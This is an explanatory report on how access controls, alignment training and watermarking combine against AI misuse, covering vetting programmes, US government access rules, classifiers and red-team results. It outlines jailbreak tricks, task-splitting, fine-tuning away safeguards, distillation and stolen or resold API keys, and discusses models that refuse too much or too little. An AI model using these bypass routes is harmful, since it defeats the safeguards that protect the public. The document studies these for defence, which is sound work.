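# Access controls, watermarking and alignment as complementary defences against misuse of AI models

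## What are the three defences, and when does each act?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use access control, alignment training and output watermarking to try to limit misuse of their models. Access control covers any rule or mechanism that determines who may use a model, which version they may use, how much they may use it and how their use is monitored. Alignment training shapes how a model behaves, and it limits misuse mainly by teaching the model to decline harmful requests or keep its help within safe limits. An output watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or audio that a detector can find later.

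Access controls let a company turn a customer away before the model processes any input. Alignment training takes effect while the model is answering. A watermark is useful only once somebody runs a detector over the content, possibly months later and in another country. Using all three may let one catch what another misses, an approach that security engineers call defence in depth.

### Models, systems and misuse

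A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted so that the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer deploys a model by letting other people use it, usually through a system that adds accounts, filters, logs and an interface. Alignment training changes the weights, while access control operates through the software and paperwork around them.

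With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers use the model through an app or an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the provider's computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Whoever does so also decides whether any filter runs, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

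*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The definition excludes accidents and incompetence, so it covers a person who gets a chatbot to draft fraudulent letters but not a chatbot that malfunctions and gives a patient bad medical advice. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and they keep to cases that most of a society would recognise as harmful.

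### One request from start to finish

Suppose a fraudster wants an AI model to write a spear-phishing email that appears to come from a bank's security team, addresses a particular customer by name and asks for a password. Suppose also that the model is closed and its provider runs every safeguard described below. Many real services don't run them all, and watermarking in particular remains patchy.

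The fraudster first needs an account. The provider can ask for identification and, as Anderljung and Hazell suggest, compare customers with lists of known scammers, potential terrorists or organisations under US trade restrictions. Banks call such checks Know Your Customer. The account also determines which version of the model the customer gets and how many requests they may send. These checks don't stop a fraudster who has a clean record or uses somebody else's login.

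The request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. Many classifiers learn fixed categories from large sets of labelled examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy along with the content and returns a decision with its reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. A developer can therefore change the policy without collecting new examples, but classification is slower. Classifiers also block harmless content. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

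OpenAI said in a statement reported by the security news outlet SC Media that, after a flag, it may block the output, send the prompt to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement, where automated and human reviewers weigh severity and repeat behaviour. Sending the prompt to a weaker model is also access control, applied mid-conversation, because it changes which version the customer can use.

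If the classifier lets the request through, the next defence is the model's own training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the developers train it to produce more like the ones rated well. A model trained this way will probably decline to write a password-stealing email if asked outright. But it has little information beyond the text it is given. The fraudster can claim to run staff training at the bank and need a realistic sample, which is plausible because banks do run such exercises.

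If the model complies, the system adds the watermark as the email is generated, typically by slightly biasing which words the model picks. A second classifier then examines the watermarked email. It has an advantage over the classifier that screened the request because it can assess the finished text instead of predicting what the model will produce.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, showed the difference between trained refusals and classifiers when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. It used several variants with different safeguards switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening, while the variants with full production safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that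 refused every request. An ordinary customer would not have noticed the gap in the model's training, because the rest of the system covered it.

The provider meanwhile logs the request, the answer and the account, so it can spot a customer who asks for forty such emails in a week and close the account. Anderljung and Hazell note that a provider can also compare a database of its outputs with text that turns up online. They list drawbacks including privacy concerns, the computing power required and false matches.

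The target receives the phishing email and forwards it to the bank it impersonates. If someone there has a detector for the provider's watermark, a positive result is evidence that the provider's model wrote the email. A simple watermark identifies only the model, so investigators need the provider's logs, and probably a warrant, to identify the fraudster, who may have stolen the target's password by then.

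Access control restricts who can use the model, alignment training affects which requests the model fulfils, and a watermark helps identify where a piece of content came from. Access control and alignment training can prevent harmful output from being produced. A watermark cannot, but it can inform people who check for it, and they may then label the content or slow its spread. It may also deter offenders who expect someone to check for it and trace the content.

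Provenance metadata serves a similar purpose to watermarking. It is signed information attached to a file that states how the file was made, as in the C2PA standard. Unlike a watermark, it is stored alongside the content, not within it, so someone can strip it out.

### Six threats

Each defence's usefulness depends on what the attacker is doing. The six situations below cover most cases and keep the same letters throughout.

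(A) In a plain harmful request, someone openly asks for working malware or instructions to make a poison.

(B) In a jailbreak, the person wants the same help but writes the input to get past the model's training. Known tricks include putting the request into Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, and opening with a string of invented exchanges in which the model has already complied. Many current models resist these tricks, but people keep finding others.

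(C) The request is dual-use or looks harmless, and the harm lies in how the answer is used. A health ministry and a terrorist might both ask where a country's defences against biological attack are weakest, and a software owner and an intruder might both ask about the software's security flaws. The software case became more serious in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at its Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Threat C also includes splitting a harmful task into small questions and asking them in separate conversations. Researchers often class this as a jailbreak, but each question looks innocent, so a defence that judges requests one at a time won't detect the harmful task.

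(D) People can use generated content to deceive others, as in phishing, propaganda or fake pictures of politicians. The harm falls on an audience that never uses the model, and the request can be as ordinary as "write a persuasive letter". In 2023, by Anderljung and Hazell's figures, 750 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo cost a fifth of a cent, so a propagandist could afford to produce a great deal.

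(E) An attacker can alter a model's weights to remove its safeguards, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques for suppressing harmful knowledge in a model. Some safeguards can be removed without training. For example, users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. To alter the weights, an attacker needs a copy of them or a provider that lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers.

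(F) Someone can copy a closed model through its outputs by sending it a large number of requests, collecting the answers and training another model on them. This technique is called distillation, and it also has many legitimate uses. The copy acquires some of the original's abilities, but not the accounts, classifiers or logs around the original. Each request may be ordinary on its own.

### Where the idea of combining them comes from

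Around 2020, much of the discussion about how AI developers should address misuse concerned which models, code and papers to release. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that this was the wrong central question. A model is information that people can copy and pass on, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use it without giving them the design. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

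The argument rests on a problem with partial disclosure. Users have either too little information to run a technology or enough to use it for good or bad purposes. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but held back the code that makes it produce text. Some users found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot, while the rest had nothing that worked. Microsoft also could not have taken the model back later, whereas a company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw a capability or close an account at any time.

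Structured access means that a user interacts with a model under controls and never holds a copy of it. OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers reached through an API, was an early example. Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern what people do with the system. Some are part of the software, including the model's alignment, and others are procedural, such as vetting. A developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could strip medical text from its training data or refuse customers who plan to diagnose people. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building their own version of it, to escape the use controls. They address E and F in the lettering above.

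This is a reason to combine defences. Alignment training needs access control, because even careful alignment is worth much less if the recipient can train it away. Access control depends less on alignment. A provider could vet its customers very thoroughly and give the approved ones a model that refuses nothing, but it would then be trusting every one of them, and anyone who stole their passwords, not to misuse it.

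A year later, Anderljung and Hazell published a scheme they call the Misuse Chain, in which an actor acquires the capabilities for a misuse, the misuse does harm by some route, and society responds. Restrictions on users and uses act at the start of the chain, as does training a model to be honest and harmless. A watermark is also added at the start, but it helps later by making the response easier. Anderljung and Hazell already noted its weakness, which is that another AI system might paraphrase the text.

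The best-known picture of the combination is the "Swiss cheese diagram" in the Second Key Update of November 2025. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. Bengio and colleagues stack four layers:

1. training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback;
2. deployment, with classifiers and other guardrails;
3. monitoring after deployment, which is where watermarks and provenance tools sit;
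4. the resilience of society at large.

The Update describes all current techniques as flawed but says that layering them should give much stronger protection. How much stronger depends on whether their flaws are independent, and the Update also mentions attacks that researchers designed to break several layers one after another.

The scheme includes access control among the measures that companies promise in their safety frameworks, as a possible response when tests find dangerous abilities, rather than as a separate layer. It changed little in 2026. The technical safeguards still cover building a safer model, monitoring and controlling it in use, and tracing its outputs afterwards. User vetting is listed alongside them as a risk-management practice.

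Other groups divide the layers differently. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, covers five current practices: filtering of training data, post-training techniques, monitoring, access control and evaluations before deployment. It omits watermarking, which is reasonable because GovAI is concerned with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and watermarking the instructions for a nerve agent would do little to reduce the harm to victims. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's defence in depth as alignment, sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Of the three defences, only alignment training is listed separately in all of these lists.

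## What can access control stop, and how do people get around it?

Access control ranges from asking for an email address to admitting only forty organisations chosen by name. All forms of it work only while the developer keeps the model's weights private.

### From open sign-up to a short list

Under the loosest arrangement, anyone can open an account, and the provider watches for abuse and closes the accounts it catches. Even then, the provider can withdraw the model or patch it. A fix to a filter on the provider's servers reaches every customer at once and leaves no old copies in use. But bans often come late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of them after they had done serious damage. One group, which Anthropic believes to be Russian spies, had already taken mail records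 from at least eight organisations.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. They hinder people who need to send many requests, such as someone trying hundreds of wordings of a jailbreak (B) or collecting answers to train a copy of the model (F), but not someone who needs only one good answer. People can get around a limit by opening more accounts, and some use large networks of proxy accounts to copy models this way.

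A regional block turns away customers from certain countries. A provider can tell roughly where a connection comes from, but a user can rent a server in a permitted country and connect through it. Regional rules are harder to get around when the provider also checks documents.

Identity verification ties an account to a real person, so a banned customer can't return just by using a new email address, and the police have somebody to question. But honest users must also hand their documents to a private company, and some don't have documents that the company accepts.

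Tiers for vetted users, by contrast, let a provider relax safeguards for customers it has checked while staying strict with everyone else. The provider does not need one level of caution to suit both a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger. In the strictest version, it selects a few organisations individually and gives no one else access to the model.

Vetting matters most for dual-use requests (C), where the wording alone doesn't reveal the purpose. Access control can draw on facts from outside the conversation, such as who the customer is, who employs them and which computer systems they are authorised to test. It does much less to prevent deceptive content (D), because the ordinary version of a model, which anyone can use, writes persuasive letters well.

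### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

One example of vetting is OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security professionals that began in early 2026. In April the company added tiers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that its models sometimes refused legitimate dual-use questions. Such refusals are hard to avoid because people who defend a system often have to attack it first.

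An individual applicant needs a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must now be a hardware security key, a small physical device that holds a secret credential. A company called Persona then checks the applicant's identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID, Know Your Customer checks and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI makes the final decision. Organisations apply separately and, under the May 2026 rules, could attest that their own sign-in systems resist phishing.

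The ID check connects a person to the account once, at enrolment, and the hardware key protects the account at every later login. The credential never leaves the key, so a thief who tricks a researcher into typing a password on a fake page still can't get in. For the same reason, OpenAI does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager, according to its help page. A member who no longer meets the requirements loses access, must verify their identity again and may not be readmitted. Support staff can't overrule a verification decision.

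OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May, set out three levels of access:

- GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, for ordinary customers;
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, in which the classifiers block less of a verified defender's work;
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for a smaller group whose work includes breaking into systems with the owner's permission.

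OpenAI also published each access level's replies to the same requests. The first request was for a working demonstration of an attack on a publicly documented flaw in web software. Defenders write such demonstrations to check that a repair has worked. At the default level, the system either blocked the conversation or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for spotting vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on.

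The second request was to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access now declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and tried it on a local test service. In the reply OpenAI published, the model did not ask who owned the website. By that point OpenAI was relying on its vetting of the user.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable, so customers who moved up an access level mainly got fewer refusals. OpenAI meant some prohibitions to apply at the higher levels too, including those on stealing credentials, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems.

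### What Daybreak changed

The programme is now called Daybreak. In August 2026, OpenAI divided it into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general-purpose model (GPT-5.6 Sol at the time) without the system-level safeguards that screen ordinary customers' cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. To compare the models, OpenAI put together a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often each model complied.

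| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here. With the outer safeguards removed, the model still refused nearly everything in this set because of its training. Only a differently trained model changed the result, so a vetting programme may have to offer a separate model. A provider can't switch off trained refusals for one customer the way it can switch off a filter. The test is OpenAI's own and consists of requests near the top of the risk range, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

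At first the specialised models were not clearly better than the general ones. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some of OpenAI's tests and lost on others. That changed in November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI said outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even where Astra did not refuse. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, lists some of OpenAI's results, including at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them. Access to the top tier now brings more ability as well as fewer refusals, so a mistake in vetting is more serious.

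OpenAI tightened the conditions for GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the model went to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval for the model and must register the internet addresses from which they will connect. The model checks in with OpenAI more often during risky tasks, according to Johnson.

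Blue members currently get fewer refusals on the GPT-6 models Sol and Luna, but still face the standard safeguards on Astra. Only Red lifts those safeguards, although OpenAI is working to extend this to Blue. To bring more people in, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services.

### Forty organisations or thousands of users

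Anthropic took a much narrower approach in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that a wide release would be too dangerous. OpenAI had a similar worry, but Fouad Matin, who works on cybersecurity there, objected to limiting access to a short list. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," he told reporters, according to Axios.

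A short list of approved customers gives thieves fewer accounts to steal and lets the provider get to know each customer. But a lot of widely used software comes from small teams that would never make a list of 40. Until access widens, these teams have to wait for somebody on the list to find the flaws in their software. A wide programme reaches more of them, but each new member is another account to steal and another person whose intentions the provider has to judge.

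There is weak evidence that restricting the strongest models kept them out of attackers' hands. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers, while attackers made heavy use of the more widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. But the restricted models also had extra safeguards and had been available for less time, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it detected. At least a few unauthorised parties apparently got access to Mythos, according to a story on thevergetoday.pages.dev, which mirrors coverage from The Verge. That is a weak source for an important claim, and it gives little detail about who they were or how they got access.

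By November the two companies had moved closer together. OpenAI was running a broad programme with a short list at the top of it.

### When the government chooses the customers

A US executive order signed in early June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days to examine a powerful model before its release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known instance of this kind of use of US export controls.

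Anthropic understood the concern to be a possible jailbreak of the safeguards limiting Fable's help with cybersecurity, and described the problem as narrow. The government was using access control to make up for a suspected failure in another defence.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, possibly because ordinary accounts don't usually record a customer's nationality. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic also asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

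Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 Sol for general release on 8 July.

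The executive order also created the category of "trusted partners", organisations that get a new model before the public does. Early access could help a power company, for example, find flaws in its software before others use the model to find them. But the order does not define a trusted partner, as Just Security pointed out in June, and it sets no length for early access. By July the government was dictating which companies got early access, according to two people quoted in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

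Officials completed the testing framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar confusion over membership of the trusted partner programme, which many companies badly wanted to join.

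Groups with different politics objected to the arrangement. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it a de facto involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion, though it accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It warned that secret criteria could let an administration give its own party's campaign the latest model before an election and deny it to the other party's, without outsiders knowing.

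Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the test questions would help developers, and perhaps attackers, prepare for them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing the threshold of computing power or capability that brings a model under review. Developers would then at least know whether their models face review. A hospital turned away by the programme would also need to know the government's criteria for choosing partners.

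The process has also left out people who might have helped. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely absent when the administration previewed the framework. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Testers look for holes in a model's safeguards, so keeping them out may leave some holes unfound.

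### Stolen keys and resold access

Most software reaches a model through an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the account and run up its bill. Programmers often leave keys in their code by mistake, and criminals search for them. Anthropic describes one French-speaking operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and searched them automatically for keys and other secrets.

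The French operator was one of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. During their break-ins, the affiliates took a victim's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue an attack on a nonprofit. The French operator also worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards, which was disguised as a police website.

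Three weeks is a long time for these groups. In another intrusion, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Throughout the three weeks, requests made with the stolen key would have counted as the legitimate owner's. The name on the account would have been little help in finding the attacker, because it belonged to another victim, although the provider would have known whom to warn.

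Hardware passkeys don't stop the use of stolen API keys, because they protect a person signing in, and a program with an API key doesn't sign in that way. Registered internet addresses, which OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, work better because a thief who copies the key to another computer can't use it there. A thief inside the customer's network might still be able to use it, and the ShinyHunters affiliates were good at getting inside networks.

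Some people get around access controls by buying access from a reseller, who opens or acquires accounts and lets strangers send requests through them. Anthropic notes that many intruders resell the access they gain to networks and services, and a working AI account can be resold in the same way. The provider sees the account holder but not the buyer. If it closes one account, the reseller can move the buyer to another, so identity checks help only to the extent that they make new accounts expensive to get.

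### Customers who pass the checks

An identity check can confirm who somebody is, but it can't show whether they will misuse a model. Some of the misusers in Anthropic's report were commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions, which may well have genuine identity documents. A record of honest work, such as rewards for reporting security flaws, would help an applicant but isn't conclusive either. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected such rewards, of $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

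A dishonest member of Daybreak Red could get a lot of help with an attack. In one example OpenAI published in August, the user asked for a tool to bypass a computer's protection for stored secrets and read data saved by the web browser. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without Daybreak Blue, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security team might use the tool to show an employer what a thief could take, but the suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's report also had a tool for stealing from browsers' password stores.

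OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, and it adds legal attestations, restrictions on approved uses and monitoring to the identity checks. These measures may deter a professional who could lose their career, but they are less likely to deter a foreign intelligence service that has placed someone at a respectable firm.

The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply. It apologised for the disruption but did not say in its notice whether anyone ineligible had gained access.

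### Uses the provider cannot see

Monitoring depends on records, and many business customers don't want the provider to keep any. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers after handling them. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but the provider can't go back over a month of traffic and notice that forty innocent-looking questions add up to one harmful task.

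Selling through another company's platform can make the records even harder to get. Both tiers of Daybreak have been available through AWS since August 2026. OpenAI still approves the customers, but AWS handles the traffic. In the version of its announcement reposted in HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), AWS promises to process requests flagged by a classifier automatically and keep them for up to 30 days. Customers don't have to share their data with OpenAI, and they can ask AWS for zero data retention. Both criminals and security firms working on clients' unrepaired flaws have good reason to request it.

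For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has tried to protect customers' privacy while still checking for misuse. Customers with zero data retention can use the model only after setting up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. In late October, OpenAI began telling members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen its safeguards, even if they had chosen not to share it. Members objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models that would compete with their own businesses. Matin told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. Some researchers may dislike even that use, since a session record can describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

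## What can alignment training stop, and what does it miss?

Alignment training makes the model refuse some requests no matter who sends them, so it can stop a customer who has passed every identity check or stolen the login of someone who has. It doesn't require identifying users or keeping logs. It works best when the request itself reveals the harm, as when somebody openly asks for a poison (A), and worst when the harm lies in something the customer has left out (C).

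### How a model learns to decline

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse. If the collection includes chemistry papers and somebody types the first lines of a recipe for a poison, the most likely continuation may well be the rest of the recipe. Refusals come from later training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the tests the company ran before releasing the models in September, describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Such versions are useful for measuring abilities that refusals would hide.

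The later training usually begins with examples. People write sample conversations, or pick good ones that a model has produced, and the developer adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. Some samples show the model refusing a request for malware, while others show it answering a question that only sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen program. The model then applies the pattern, more or less well, to requests the samples don't cover.

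The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs far more ratings than people can supply. The developer therefore typically trains a second model to predict what the raters would prefer, and adjusts the main model towards replies with a high predicted score. If raters prefer a polite refusal to working malware, the main model becomes more likely to refuse requests for malware. Bengio and colleagues point out that human ratings can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong, and that the model learns these faults too. For example, if raters favour caution too much, the model will refuse to answer nurses who ask about overdoses.

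Developers also let a model do some of the rating, using written principles. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Written principles can cover cases that no rater has seen, and outsiders can read them and object. But the document influences the weights during training and doesn't run as a check on each answer, so the finished model may still depart from it.

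In adversarial training, the developer attacks its own model, collects the inputs that made it give harmful help, and trains it to refuse them. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe better methods for doing this, but also attackers who kept finding new inputs that worked. The training set can only contain attacks that someone on the developer's side has thought of. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

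Because a flat refusal is often the wrong answer, developers train models to give the safe part of an answer and leave out the rest, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked for help with a covert influence campaign. Mythos 5.1 helped with the ordinary campaign messages but declined to write the coordinated posting schedule or the fake account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

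Partial answers are harder to judge than refusals. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name the dose for an injection but then described in detail how to make injecting safer, as a drugs charity might. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders marked many such replies as failures because they gave procedural detail, even when the replies discouraged drug use.

### Why developers add classifiers as well

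A jailbreak that gets the model to help still has to get past the safety classifiers, and the provider can replace a classifier without changing the model. Fable 5 was taken offline by export restrictions that followed a jailbreak. When it came back at the start of July 2026, it had a new classifier that blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Retraining the model against the same jailbreak would probably have taken longer and might have changed its behaviour elsewhere.

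Classifiers used to need a lot of computing power because a second large model had to check everything the first one wrote. The design in Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* has two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that needs very little computing power, checks the main model's internal activity during every exchange. If the activity looks suspicious, the probe passes the exchange to a stronger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together because an answer that looks innocent by itself can look quite different beside the request. In the tests behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the final system needed less than a fortieth of the extra computing power of an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange.

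Keeping some rules outside the weights also lets a company sell one model under different rules. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released in November use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with approved projects in those fields can apply for Mythos.

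Classifiers have to work with rough rules. Fable 5.1 lets any customer search for security flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but blocks the same search in a compiled program, the machine-readable version that users receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. The classifier also blocks people who have good reasons to examine a compiled program.

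Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every million requests are attempts to make a biological weapon, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. It would block 99 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive programming than Fable 5 did at launch. Anthropic deliberately kept Fable 5.1 stricter than Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

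The harm these errors cause is one reason to limit the strictest classifiers to a few fields where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic. Trained refusals cover a much wider range of requests, including those for help with stalking, extremist propaganda and illegal drugs.

### How often the training works

Anthropic tests trained refusals with two sets of single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. One set contains clearly harmful requests, and the company measures how often the model's reply gives no help with the harm. The other contains requests on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and the company measures how often it refuses. Anthropic ran both sets without its production classifiers, so the results mostly reflect the model's training and, in the Claude app, the system prompt (instructions that the provider places before every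 conversation).

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, API | Safe replies to harmful requests, app | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The system prompt reduced the share of harmful requests that got some help from Fable 5.1 from about one in 19 to about one in 200. Wrongful refusals rose from none to roughly one in 300, which seems a reasonable trade-off. But businesses that reach the model through the API write their own system prompts. Anthropic encourages them to include safety instructions, but a fraudster with an API account has no reason to do so.

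Both sets leave out dual-use requests, so a model can score close to 100% on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests and still handle dual-use ones badly. Averages also hide subjects a model handles badly. For example, most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs.

Misuse is harder to stop in longer conversations. To test this, Anthropic's policy staff describe a user with a harmful aim, another Claude model plays that user, and graders check whether the tested model behaves properly throughout. Fable 5.1 did so in 84% of conversations about child safety through the API and 100% in the app. Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes gave way on a point it had already refused. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist if the user called the request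 an academic or historical exercise.

Newer models do not always refuse better. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. The opposite happened with Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports tests of it as an agent, able to run programs and operate a computer instead of only writing text. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Developers seem to be trading helpfulness on legitimate tasks against refusal of malicious ones at least as much as they are improving both.

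### What a jailbreak costs

Developers hire specialists to try to break a model's safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming, because refusal rates on ordinary requests don't show how well the model resists a determined attacker. The most worrying discovery would be a universal jailbreak, which works on a whole class of harmful requests. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, and none found a jailbreak that could consistently extract detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

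Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards switched on. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The firm found no universal jailbreak and no working attack that Fable produced alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

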